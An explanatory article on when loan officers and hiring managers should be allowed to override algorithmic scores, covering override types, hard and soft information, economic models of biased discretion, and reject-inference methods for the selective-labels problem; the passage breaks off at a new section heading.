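# Manager and Loan-Officer Discretion Against Algorithmic Screening in Hiring and Lending

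## How a score screens applicants and where people can depart from it

Lenders and employers often rank applicants by a score, which a statistical model computes from facts about each person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan or do well in a job. In most firms, loan officers, recruiters and hiring managers keep some discretion, meaning the freedom to depart from the score. They can act on information that no form asks for. But they may also be swayed by favoritism, a sales target or a bad hunch, so firms have to decide how much discretion to allow.

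Credit scoring came into common use in US mortgage lending in the mid-1990s, according to Dan Immergluck in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of comments from lenders, academics and consumer advocates. Testing spread through hiring a little later. In *Selecting Applicants* (2019), the economist Alex Frankel cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that the share of American employers testing applicants before hiring rose from 26% in 2001 to 57% by 2013.

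SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. In a 2026 survey summarized in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment*, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In Ireland, however, The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications. In the EU, 92% of banks deploy AI, and the European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate figure for it.

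### A loan application

Suppose a woman asks her bank for $15,000 to buy a used car. She fills in a form with her income, employer, rent and how long she has worked at her job. The bank orders her report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have paid their debts. Software then assigns points to items from the form and the report, and the sum is her score. *Installment Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, lists the usual items, including steady employment, length of credit history, reported delinquencies and recently opened accounts.

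The developers' definition of failure determines what that sum predicts. They start from old accounts with known outcomes and label each one good or bad. For the credit bureau scores in the OCC handbook, a good account has no missed payments or an isolated one. A bad account is seriously delinquent or worse, which includes bankruptcy, repossession and charge-off (when the bank records the debt as a loss). Vendors update these models with two credit reports on the same person, 24 months apart. The earlier report supplies the predictors and the later one supplies the outcome. So the score ranks applicants by their chance of falling seriously behind within about two years. It does not estimate how much money the bank would lose or how much interest it would collect first.

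The bank's management then sets a cutoff, the score below which the rule rejects an applicant. According to the OCC, a bank can choose the cutoff to aim for a certain number of new accounts, a tolerable rate of losses, or profit. Aiming only for a number of accounts may be the least desirable method, since it ignores how the accounts will perform.

To set the cutoff by profit, suppose a loan that goes well earns the bank *g* and a loan that goes bad costs it *l*. If *p* is the chance that the loan goes bad, lending pays when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*, or when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With $1,000 to gain and $9,000 to lose, the bank should lend up to a 10% chance of failure. In practice, banks also move the cutoff for reasons that have little to do with any one applicant, such as changes in competition, pressure from regulators or consumer groups for easier or tighter credit,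 or a model that has become less accurate with age.

If the cutoff is 640 and the woman scores 630, what happens next depends on how the bank organizes its underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. Underwriting can be automated, with software deciding, or manual, with a person deciding, and many lenders mix the two. Stanley Longhofer, a real-estate economist who wrote one of the San Francisco Fed comments, describes mortgage lenders as sorting files into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve nearly all of the Yes files, unless something changes, such as a sudden layoff. The No pile is small because people with very poor prospects rarely complete an application. An underwriter reviews the Maybes, looking for strengths or circumstances that make up for the shortcomings.

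Longhofer calls "override" a misnomer in mortgage lending because, he argues, the score only identifies the files that a person needs to review. This fairly describes a lender with a large Maybe pile, but it fits less well where a bank has a single cutoff and expects its staff to follow it.

A person can also step in before the score exists, because somebody has to enter the applicant's income and decide whether overtime counts. Berg, Puri and Rocholl's *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* concerns a lender that bases its loans on recorded data alone and rewards its officers for loan volume. Those officers have no formal say over approval, but they enter the data.

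After seeing the score, the officer may approve or decline the loan, or change the offer. The car buyer might get only $10,000, or the full amount at a higher rate. Banks use scores to set credit limits and price tiers as well as to accept or reject applicants, so an officer can depart from the score on any of these. *Impact of mortgage soft information in loan pricing on default prediction* treats the interest rate as a second decision, made after approval, that the lender's impression of the borrower can influence.

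### A job application

Suppose a man applies for a customer-service job. Software parses his résumé, extracting his skills and past jobs into separate fields, and compares them with the posting. He also takes an online test. At many companies, nobody reads the résumé or offers an interview if the applicant does poorly on the test, according to press reports cited by Frankel. If he passes, a manager interviews him, decides whether to hire him, and sometimes has a say over his starting pay.

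Developers have a harder time choosing what to predict in hiring than in lending, because jobs have no single event like a missed payment. They may train the model on how long earlier workers stayed, on their output, or on supervisors' ratings. Some train it on which past applicants recruiters moved forward, but that model predicts recruiters' decisions, which may not match how well applicants would do the job.

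The cutoff also works differently in lending and hiring. A bank can usually make one more loan, but an employer with five vacancies hires five people. Frankel's model therefore fixes in advance the share of applicants the firm will hire. When the share is fixed, the effective cutoff rises and falls with the quality of the other applicants, and a manager who hires a lower-scoring person passes over a higher-scoring one.

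In Frankel's account, the firm and the manager both see the test result, but only the manager knows her impression of the interview. Similarly, a lender's head office can read the car buyer's score and file, but the loan officer has also talked to her. In both hiring and lending, a review is hybrid if a model makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Some laws require this for certain decisions.

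### Low-side and high-side overrides

An override is a human decision that departs from the score's recommendation. In a low-side override the person accepts an applicant whom the score would reject; in a high-side override the person rejects an applicant whom the score would accept. The names refer to the side of the cutoff on which the applicant's score falls. Six invented loan applicants, with the cutoff at 640, show how the labels work:

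| Applicant | Score | Score's recommendation | Officer's decision | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 710 | Accept | Accept | No override |
| B | 665 | Accept | Reject | High-side override |
| C (the car buyer) | 630 | Reject | Accept | Low-side override |
| D | 615 | Reject | Reject | No override |
| E | 590 | Reject | Reject | No override |
| F | 560 | Reject | Reject | No override |

The OCC computes a separate rate for each type of override. The high-side rate is the share of applicants at or above the cutoff who were rejected, in this example one of two, or 50%. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cutoff who were approved, here one of four, or 25%. Both differ from the share of all the officer's decisions that are overrides, which is a third, so it matters which figure a bank reports.

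Usage varies a little outside the regulator's handbook. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), by the compliance firm Asurity, applies the same two words to loan terms, so a lower rate than the algorithm set is also a low-side override. Asurity uses "exception" for the wider class of decisions that do not fully follow the lender's credit and pricing policies.

### Hard and soft information

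The usual argument for discretion is that the loan officer or manager has information the model lacks. Hard information is facts a firm can record as numbers and someone who never met the applicant can check, such as income or a test score. Soft information is knowledge that's hard to record or verify, such as an impression from an interview or the reason for a missed payment.

In *Information*, a survey of the finance literature on hard and soft information, Liberti and Petersen (2018) treat the two as ends of a continuum. A loan officer can rate a borrower's honesty as 3 on a scale, but the rating is hard information only if every colleague who reads it would mean the same thing by a 3. Hard information also lets a firm separate collecting it from making the decision, because the person who types in an income figure need not know how the bank will use it. The person who collects soft information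 often also makes the decision, and may not know until then which part of a long conversation was useful.

The car buyer's file contains both hard and soft information. Suppose she missed several payments two years ago while she was ill and has since recovered. The missed payments are hard information, and they lower her score. Her explanation is softer, though a letter from a hospital would make it easier to verify. Longhofer describes a very similar case as one where an underwriter may want to consider the explanation but a scoring model cannot, because the past data contain too few cases like it.

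Information can move along the continuum as firms collect more data. A merchant's reputation for paying his debts is a well-documented example. Liberti and Petersen explain that before the nineteenth-century credit agencies, American merchants mostly gave credit to people they had dealt with repeatedly. Better transport and communications then brought orders from strangers. Agencies, the first founded in 1841, gathered facts and rumors from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two ratings, one for wealth and one for ability and willingness to pay. A seller could now act on the ratings without knowing the customer or the informant. This process, which economists call "hardening", loses some of the detail and context that relationship lenders hope to keep.

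Loan officers sometimes harden soft information themselves by turning their opinion of a firm's strategy or management into a numerical input to its credit score (Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro, 2016). The score then includes some of the officer's judgment before anyone compares it with a cutoff, so a low override rate at such a bank would not show that its officers have little influence.

### Three reasons to depart from a score

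A person who overrides a score may have better information, have a different goal from the firm's, or be making a mistake. Frankel's model helps separate the first two. Each applicant has a quality *Q*, the value to the firm of hiring that person, which nobody observes directly. The firm and the manager both see a test result *T*. Only the manager sees a signal *S* from the interview, and she has a bias *B* for or against the applicant. The firm wants the hires with the highest *Q*, while the manager wants those with the highest *Q* + *B*.

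A manager might hire an applicant whose test result alone implies an expected quality of 50, even though the cutoff is 55. She may have learned in the interview that he once ran a busy help desk, which his résumé leaves out, and correctly raised her estimate to 60. Or she may have learned nothing about his work and still estimate his quality at 50, but value sharing an office with him as much as 10 more points of quality. Or she may add 10 points to her estimate because he seems confident, although his manner predicts nothing about his ability.

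The second case is an agency problem, in which the decision-maker and the firm want different things. This also arises in lending because, as Liberti and Petersen point out, loan officers lend the bank's capital and not their own. An officer who earns a bonus on volume has a reason to approve the car buyer whether or not he believes her story.

The third case can arise without a bad motive. *Making Sense of Soft Information* examines whether behavioral biases can keep loan officers from interpreting soft information correctly, even when they want to make good loans. In Frankel's model, the manager knows how to read her own signal, so there is no separate term for misreading it. One of his examples is borderline, though, because a manager who is good at judging social skills but gives them too much weight might be indulging a taste or sincerely misjudging what the job needs.

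In all three cases, the firm's records show the same thing, a score below the cutoff, an acceptance and the name of the person who decided. A field for the reason is of limited help because the person who made the override fills it in, and an officer doing a friend a favor can cite steady employment as easily as anyone else. The number of overrides is also ambiguous, since the same count could reflect a flawed score or unlawful discrimination. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo, another of the San Francisco Fed's contributors, reads a high override rate as a possible sign that the score omits important risk factors and needs rebuilding. The Fed's questions to the contributors raised the worry that inconsistent overrides could amount to unlawful discrimination.

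Outcomes can help tell the cases apart, but someone first has to choose which outcome to count, and the firm sees outcomes only for applicants it accepted (the problem of selective labels).

### Default, job tenure and profit

Default, the borrower's failure to repay as agreed, is the most common yardstick in lending. It is easy to record and close to what credit scores predict, but it leaves out the size of the loss. On a 36-month loan, a borrower who stops paying in month 2 and one who stops in month 30 can get the same label, though the later defaulter has repaid most of the debt. Default also leaves out the good customers whom the bank turned away, so a bank could avoid all defaults by rejecting everyone.

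Profit includes both losses and interest, so judging overrides by profit can reverse a conclusion based on defaults alone. In the earlier example, the bank gains $1,000 on a good loan and loses $9,000 on a bad one. If its officers make 100 low-side overrides and 12 go bad, the bank earns $88,000 and loses $108,000, for a net loss of $20,000. If the officers had charged enough to earn $1,500 on each good loan, with the same 12 failures, the bank would have made $24,000. The default rate is 12% in both cases, so it would not show the difference.

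Profit is an imperfect measure too. It depends on how the bank allocates its costs and how long it waits before calculating it. The OCC mentions total earnings, return on risk assets and return on total assets as possible targets, and these may favor different cutoffs. None of them includes the loan's effect on the borrower, who may be worse off at the higher price, or the harm to someone who is refused but would have repaid.

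Employers often judge a hire by job tenure, the time a worker stays. Payroll systems already record it, so no one has to rate the worker, and a worker who quits within weeks never earns back the cost of hiring and training. Tenure doesn't measure the work itself. A slow clerk who stays four years counts as a better hire than a quick one who leaves after two, and a worker promoted to another division may count as a departure, depending on the firm's records. The profit from each hire would be a better measure, but in most jobs people work together and no one can say how much each person contributed.

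## When a firm gains by letting people overrule a score

A firm gains from overrides when the benefit of its managers' knowledge exceeds the harm from their biases and mistakes. Economic models of this trade-off help show which behavior should worry a firm and what it should allow when it cannot see why a manager departed from the score.

### Why informed and biased managers both make exceptions

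Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, model a firm that hires through a manager. A test sorts applicants into green and yellow. The greens are better on average, but some yellows are better than some greens. The firm hires a fixed share of applicants, and there are enough greens to fill every job. An exception means hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one.

If *a* is an applicant's value to the firm, the manager's payoff from hiring that person is

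(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *b* is anything else that draws her to the applicant and *k*, between 0 and 1, is her bias. At *k* = 0 she wants what the firm wants, and at *k* = 1 she ignores quality altogether. She knows *b*, which has no connection with quality or the test result. She has to estimate *a* from the test and from a private signal, *s* = *a* + noise, such as her impression of an interview. Less noise means better information. The firm sees none of *s*, *b* and *k*.

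Honest mistakes count as bias in this model. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a manager's estimate can be split into a part that tracks true ability and an error unrelated to ability, which plays the role of *b*. The model therefore treats favoritism and overconfidence alike, although a firm might use different remedies for them.

Green applicants start ahead because of their test scores, and a yellow applicant overtakes them only if the manager's opinion of that applicant is high enough. A manager with no bias and no information of her own would rate every yellow below every green and make no exceptions. Better information makes her opinions vary more within each color, so more yellows overtake greens. Bias also leads more yellows to overtake greens, because a biased manager gives less weight to quality, which is all the test measures.

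As an invented example, suppose greens are one unit better on average, and quality within each color and *b* both have a variance of 1. If an unbiased manager's interview noise has a variance of 3, she prefers the yellow applicant in about 8% of random yellow-green pairs. Cutting the noise variance to 1 raises this to 16%. Keeping it at 3 and raising *k* to 0.5 gives 26%.

The quality of the hires is more informative than the number of exceptions. An unbiased manager makes an exception only when she expects the yellow applicant to be better, so her hires improve as her information does. Hoffman and colleagues prove that more bias always lowers the average quality of hires if the manager's information stays the same. Their proof that better information helps covers only the unbiased manager. A biased manager with better information may also rely less on the test, and their formula does not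 guarantee that her hires improve.

A firm can compare managers who hire from similar applicants. If those who overrule the score more often end up with worse hires, bias or mistakes must be part of the reason. Hoffman and colleagues report this pattern in the records of 15 firms.

If the firm bans exceptions, it hires greens at random. An unbiased manager with full discretion does at least as well, since she could also choose greens at random. A manager with *k* = 1 and full discretion makes worse hires than the firm would get under the ban, because she hires from both colors without regard to quality. At some level of bias between these two, the ban and full discretion are equally good.

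### One exception that helps and one that hurts

Frankel's model includes an applicant's quality *Q*, a test result *T*, the manager's private signal *S* and the manager's bias *B*. Suppose, for example, that *Q* averages 0 across applicants and has a variance of 1, and that *T* and *S* each equal *Q* plus noise with a variance of 1. The best estimate of *Q* is then (*T* + *S*)/3. The divisor is 3 because the manager gives the known average of 0 as much weight as *T* and *S* each get.

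| Manager | Person hired | Expected quality | Person passed over | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | *T* = 0, *S* = 2 | 0.67 | *T* = 1, *S* = −1 | 0 |
| Has a liking worth 1 for the weaker applicant | *T* = 0, *S* = 0 | 0 | *T* = 1, *S* = 1 | 0.67 |

The unbiased manager correctly prefers the applicant who tested worse, and the firm gains 0.67. The biased manager adds 1 to the weaker applicant's value of 0, so he prefers that applicant to one worth 0.67, and the firm loses 0.67. In both cases, the firm sees a manager hire an applicant who scored 0 on the test over one who scored 1.

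Based on the test results alone, the firm would expect to lose 0.5 from either exception. Banning exceptions would prevent both the bad hire and the good one.

### Acceptance rates and a floor on the average score

In *Selecting Applicants* (*Econometrica*, 2021), Frankel looks for the best rule between banning discretion and allowing it fully. He starts with a firm that knows how informed and biased its manager is in general, but not what she thinks of any one applicant. The firm sets an acceptance rate for each test result, and the manager picks her favorites among the applicants with that result.

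The firm finds the best hiring rate for each test score by comparing the last person hired at each score. If the last hire among people who scored 1 is better, on average, than the last hire among people who scored 2, the firm should hire one more person who scored 1 and one fewer who scored 2. The rates are best when no such change would help.

The firm also has to discount the manager's enthusiasm, since some of it is bias. In the example, suppose her likes and dislikes have a variance of 1/6. Her interviews add the same variance to her estimates of people with equal test results, so half of any gap in her opinion of two such people reflects quality and half reflects taste. If *U* is her overall opinion of an applicant (expected quality plus bias), the applicant's expected quality for the firm is *T*/4 + *U*/2 under Frankel's formulas. The firm should then take someone who scored one point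 lower only if the manager's opinion of that person is at least half a unit higher.

At each test result, the manager's opinions form a bell curve. As the test result rises, the center of the curve moves up and the opinion needed for a job moves down. The share of people who clear the bar therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near 100%, which makes an S-curve. A more biased manager should face a steeper curve, with hiring more dependent on the test, and a better-informed one should face a flatter curve. Applying the formulas to a firm that hires 20% of its applicants gives these acceptance rates:

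| Test result | Exceptions banned | Full discretion | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 31% |
| 2 | 100% | 66% | 89% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | over 99% |
| **Average quality of hires** | **0.99** | **1.02** | **1.07** |

The best rule mostly stops the manager from hiring people who scored 0 and from turning away people who scored 2 or 3. It hardly changes her decisions about people who scored 1.

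When the bias is stronger, with a variance of 1, average quality is 0.72 under full discretion, 1.01 under the best rule, and still 0.99 under the ban. In this example, full discretion beats a ban only if the variance of the bias is below 2/9. The best rule always beats a ban, but with a strongly biased manager its advantage is so small that a firm might reasonably choose the ban for its simplicity.

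Setting a separate rate for every test result would be awkward. Frankel proves that the firm can get the same hires by setting a minimum for the average test result of the manager's hires and otherwise letting her choose whom to hire. In the example with the milder bias, the minimum is 1.83. Without it, she would choose people who average 1.53, while a ban on exceptions would give an average of 1.98.

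The floor works because a manager who hires someone with a low score has to make up the points elsewhere, by giving up someone she likes for someone who scored higher. She therefore saves her exceptions for the people she feels most strongly about. Part of that feeling comes from what she learned in the interview, so these tend to be the better exceptions. At a floor of 1.83, she acts as if each test point were worth half a unit of her own opinion, which is the weight the firm wants.

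Either manager in the worked example could still make her exception under a floor. The firm never finds out which exceptions were justified, and benefits only on average. A floor has an advantage over a cap on the number of exceptions because it penalizes a large gap in scores more than a small one.

A firm usually does not know how biased or well informed a manager is. Frankel finds that, under some conditions on the mix of managers, the best rule is still a floor on the average score of the people hired. Managers with strong biases or very good information hire right at the floor, while others may choose a higher average. If the firm is unsure only about bias, it gains nothing from letting the average vary and can fix it in advance. Flexibility helps when the firm is unsure how well informed the manager is, because the firm and the manager both want a well-informed manager to hire more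 people with low scores.

The firm then has to stick to the floor it set. When a manager chooses an average above that floor, the firm would like to require an even higher one, but if she expected that, she would choose a different average to begin with.

A firm could also learn about a manager from her past hires. In the normal case, it can use the average test result of the people she chose under full discretion to infer how widely her opinions vary, and their average quality to infer how much of that variation was information. But she may change her choices if she knows the firm will use them to set her next contract, and results for any one manager may be slow to arrive. Frankel suggests pooling results across managers, or trying different floors and comparing how the hires turn out.

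### Where the floor runs into trouble

The proofs assume so many applicants that chance differences between pools disappear. A firm with one vacancy has only one score to average, so its floor is an ordinary cutoff. Moderate numbers of applicants may be enough, though. In Frankel's simulated pools of 12 to 96 applicants, with a third of them hired, the floor achieved a large share of the best possible result and did better than sorting test results into bands and setting an acceptance rate for each. A firm might still have to lower the floor when a pool is unusually weak.

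The model is a poor fit for lending because the number of hires is fixed. If a manager likes every applicant a little more, her choices don't change, because she has the same number of places to fill. But a loan officer paid a bonus for volume can approve more loans. If the bank set only a floor on the average score, a month with many strong applicants would leave the officer room to approve a lot of weak ones. Frankel cites earlier work by Che, Dessein and Kartik on this kind of conflict, in which the manager ranks candidates as the firm does but is too keen to hire.

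Frankel also assumes that a firm can't pay managers according to how well their hires do. If it could, it could weaken the managers' bias directly and allow them more discretion. This is harder when the firm can measure only some of what it cares about. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned agents*, find that such a firm may do better with a manager whose preferences differ from its own. Suppose the firm can measure how long workers stay but not how they treat customers. A bonus for long tenure would lead most recruiters to neglect manners, but a recruiter who cares more about manners than the firm does would offset this.

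A further assumption is that, among applicants with the same test result, those a manager likes more are better on average. This could be false if the applicants she likes most are mostly her friends. *Supplement to “Selecting Applicants”* (Frankel, 2021) covers this case, in which the best rule may use a lottery among some applicants with the same test result so that the manager can't favor the ones she likes most. If there were no useful test and applicants were worse on average the more she liked them, the firm would do better to hire at random than to let her choose.

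The manager also sees the test results before she decides. In the normal case, if the firm knows her type, it could do better by hiding the results and asking her to report her private signal for each applicant. True reports would have a known variance and a known covariance with the test results. If her reports matched both figures, the firm would combine them with the test results. Otherwise, it would choose applicants at random. False reports with the right variance would have a lower covariance, so she would do best to tell the truth. An employer is unlikely to know these figures precisely enough to use this scheme, but the scheme suggests a benefit from collecting a manager's opinion before she sees the score.

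### Who takes the trouble to learn about an applicant

In Frankel's model, the manager gets her private signal without any effort. In practice, a careful interview or a visit to a borrower's shop takes time, and managers and loan officers have less reason to do either if they can't act on what they learn. A rule that limits discretion can therefore reduce the private information that makes discretion valuable.

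Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyzed this problem in their 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A head office with the right to decide but no information of its own will usually approve the loan officer's recommendation if their interests are close enough, which gives the officer real authority. If head office learns more for itself, it overrules the officer more often, so the officer has less reason to investigate.

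For example, suppose the officer values getting his preferred decision at 1, and head office finds its own preferred decision 60% of the time. If head office has formal authority, the officer's investigation matters only in the other 40% of cases, so finding his preferred decision is worth 0.4 to him. If the officer has formal authority instead, he can still follow head office when he learns nothing. If head office's choice would suit him half the time, following it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so finding his preferred decision himself is worth an additional 0.7. Delegation gives him more reason to investigate, but the firm loses control when his interests conflict with its own.

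An accurate score, like a better-informed head office, improves decisions directly but may also make managers interview less carefully. Setting a minimum average score for the people hired should limit this carelessness, because a manager can still use what she learns in interviews. Frankel's model does not count that benefit.

Jeremy Stein applied a similar argument to large organizations in a 2002 paper, *Information Production and Capital Allocation*. In his model, managers research their own projects, and the firm divides its capital among those projects. In a small, decentralized firm, the person who does the research also controls the money and can act on soft information. In a hierarchy, superiors can move the money elsewhere, and a manager can't prove to them that a borrower is honest or a shop well run. Managers therefore do less research, because they know it may be wasted.

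Hard information can reverse this result. A manager who can document a strong case may win capital from other parts of the firm, so a hierarchy can give her more reason to do the research. Stein's argument implies that small banks should have an advantage in lending that depends on knowing the borrower, such as small-business loans, and large banks in lending that relies on recorded data.

This makes it harder to judge how much discretion is worth. If a large bank has followed its scores strictly for years, its officers may know little beyond the file, and a test of their judgment would show little benefit. But they might have learned more if the bank had let them use their judgment.

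Discretion may also matter to the people who exercise it. *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions* (Fish, Sen and Ziani, 2025) compares processes in which one person makes the final decisions with processes that spread them among many people. Spreading decisions out can empower individuals and groups, though it may be less efficient. Automated systems are often easier to run centrally, and some have to be, so a university that adopts one may also take choices away from its departments. Frankel's firm cares only about the quality of its hires, so it would ignore that loss. The loss might still hurt a firm, because limits on discretion could demoralize managers, as Hoffman and colleagues warn.

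## Judging overrides when rejected applicants' outcomes are never seen

In the selective labels problem, the outcome label (repaid or defaulted, stayed or quit) exists only for the people a bank or employer selected. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in 2017, though credit analysts had been proposing remedies since the 1970s.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company on using machine learning for very small loans. He could check whether borrowers had repaid when the loan officer had approved loans the model would have rejected, but there was no repayment data for applicants the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

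### How wide the gap is

The default rate for all applicants has two parts:

(share accepted × default rate of accepted applicants) + (share rejected × default rate rejected applicants would have had)

Suppose a bank accepts 60% of applicants and 5% of those accepted default. Accepted applicants who default then make up 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, of all applicants. The default rate among the 40% who were rejected is unknown, so the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 43%, if every one would have defaulted.

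The range is 40 points wide because the bank rejected 40% of its applicants. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, derive this result for missing data in general and stress that a bigger sample does not narrow the range. With ten times as many applicants, the bank would still lack outcomes for 40% of them.

Narrowing the range requires a different kind of data or an assumption. The most common assumption is that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The crudest version ignores characteristics and puts the default rate for all applicants at 5%, the same as for accepted applicants. That is hard to believe when a bank rejects people because it expects them to default.

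A weaker assumption limits how much the default rates of accepted and rejected applicants can differ. If the bank is confident that between 5% and 25% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, it can conclude that the overall default rate is between 5% and 13%. Dominitz and Manski favor assumptions of this kind because stronger ones give more precise but less credible conclusions. They also dispute the popular view that recording more facts about each applicant makes "missing at random" a safer assumption, since outcomes can be missing at random after accounting for a few facts but not after accounting for more.

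### Grading low-side and high-side overrides

When a bank lends to an applicant who scored below the cutoff (a low-side override), it learns how the loan turns out. It also knows that if it had followed the cutoff, it would have made no loan and earned nothing.

Suppose an officer approves 100 applicants below the cutoff. The score predicts that 20% of them will default, and 15 do. As in the earlier example, each good loan earns $1,000 and each bad one loses $9,000, so the bank breaks even at a 10% default rate. The 85 good loans earn $85,000 and the 15 bad ones lose $135,000, so the bank loses $50,000. If the prediction was right, approving 100 such applicants at random would have lost $100,000, so the officer chose better than chance, but the bank would have avoided the $50,000 loss by following the cutoff.

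The officer in this example may well have useful soft information, but he approves too many people. His strongest 30 cases might have made money. A bank that compares his results only with the prediction would encourage him to continue, and one that looks only at the loss might ban overrides when it could have profited by allowing fewer of them.

A hundred loans is also a small sample. If the true default rate were 20%, 15 or fewer loans would default by chance about 13% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, 15 or more would default about 7% of the time. The 20% prediction may also be unreliable, because a bank that usually follows its cutoff has few loans below it to estimate from, and earlier officers chose who got those loans.

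Now suppose the officer refuses 100 applicants above the cutoff, for whom the score predicts a 6% default rate. If the prediction is right, he cost the bank $40,000 in profit. If he noticed warning signs that aren't reflected in the score and 15% would have defaulted, he saved the bank $50,000. The bank's accounts look the same in both cases because it made none of these loans.

D'Amour points out that the lender loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. A bank that reviews only the outcomes it can see will catch officers who are too generous but miss those who are too strict, which may teach officers to refuse when in doubt.

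Hiring exceptions combine both problems, though the employer can learn something if it later hires the person who was passed over.

### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected credit applicants would have repaid, using methods called reject inference. The statisticians Hand and Henley reviewed these methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) and concluded that the characteristics of rejected applicants can't help without further assumptions or information from elsewhere.

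**Reweighting** makes accepted applicants stand in for similar people whom the lender rejected. The analyst builds a model of the lender's past decisions and uses it to sort all applicants into bands by their chance of acceptance. If a band contains 50 accepted and 150 rejected applicants, each accepted applicant gets a weight of 200/50, or 4. If 5 of the 50 defaulted, the band counts as having 20 defaults among 200 people. The analyst then fits a new credit model to the weighted data.

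Reweighting requires accepted and rejected applicants in the same band to be equally risky. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) explains Hand and Henley's objection that this assumption fails if the old decisions depended on something relevant to default that the new model leaves out. Officers often base overrides on such information. Reweighting also needs some accepted applicants in every band. A bank that never departs from its cutoff has none below it, and a bank that allows overrides has only those an officer singled out.

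In **extrapolation**, the analyst fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict how each rejected applicant would have behaved, labels each one good or bad, and fits a new model to everyone. This is valid only if the recorded facts predict default in the same way in both groups. Even then, the new model hardly differs from the old one, because the added labels are the old model's own predictions. Those labels also make the new model look more precise than it is.

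**Parcelling** lets the analyst assume that rejected applicants are riskier. Suppose 10% of accepted applicants in a score band defaulted. The analyst might guess that 15% of the 200 rejected applicants in that band would have defaulted, and randomly label 30 of them bad. The method works if the guess is right, but the lender can't confirm the guess from its own records.

Credit-bureau records add information about rejected applicants, many of whom borrow from another lender. Crook and Banasik describe a test by Ash and Meester on business leases, in which using these records brought the estimated share of bad accounts much closer to the truth than a model of accepted applicants alone. The records cover only applicants whom another lender accepted, perhaps for a smaller loan or at a different price. Some lenders use a later bureau score instead of the repayment record. This assumes that accepted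 and declined applicants with the same later score would have performed equally well, as Gregory and Etimova (2013) note in *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, a presentation for the credit bureau Experian.

**Accepting some applicants at random** lets the bank observe outcomes for a representative sample of the people it would have rejected, so it doesn't have to make assumptions about them. The bank loses money on the extra defaults.

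Random or near-universal acceptance also lets researchers test the other methods. Crook and Banasik had data on about 12,200 people who applied for a British credit product in 1997, when the lender accepted almost everyone but recorded whom its scoring model would have rejected (about a third). They compared models by the probability that each would rank a random good borrower above a random bad one. This was 0.782 for a model built only on applicants the scoring model would have accepted and 0.784 for one built on everybody. Even perfect inference of the rejected applicants' outcomes could therefore have added only about 0.002, and reweighting lowered the figure to 0.777.

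The missing outcomes were a bigger problem when the lender tried to judge its model. The model built on accepted applicants classified 76% of accepted applicants correctly but only 71% of all applicants, so testing it only on accepted applicants would overstate its accuracy for the whole pool.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, ran a newer test with microloans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% defaulted (missed at least three months of payments), compared with 39% of the applicants it had accepted in the usual way. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If those rates applied to the random sample, the two-part formula implies that between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

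The researchers trained a model with each method and measured the share of bad loans among the random applicants the model would have approved, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Assumption | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label all of them bad | None would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Label them by bureau score | Equal scores mean equal risk | 25.1% |
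| Extrapolation | The model of accepted applicants fits rejected ones | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | The analyst adds the right amount of risk | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | Accepted applicants are a good enough guide | 23.9% |
| Reweighting | Similar applicants carry equal risk | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | The model can label selected cases reliably | 22.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so parcelling did no better than ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method first sets aside the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because a model of accepted applicants is least reliable for them. It also sets aside those most like the accepted ones, because they add little information. It then uses the model to label only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions have high confidence.

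Like Crook and Banasik, they found that evaluating a model properly helped more than training it differently. Their evaluation method gives each rejected applicant a random label, based on the default risk that an earlier score implied, then repeats this many times and averages the model's results. Its estimates of the bad-loan share were off by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points when they tested on accepted applicants only. They estimate that using the method to choose an acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8%.

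Monedo approved its loans automatically, though, so these results may not carry over to a lender whose officers often intervene. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated such a lender by overriding some of the score's decisions using a fact the model didn't have. Once overrides affected more than 20% of applications, their method did worse than a Heckman model, which estimates the acceptance decision and the default risk together and allows hidden factors to affect both. On the Monedo data, the Heckman model did about as well as ignoring the rejected applicants.

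### What a model learns from past approvals

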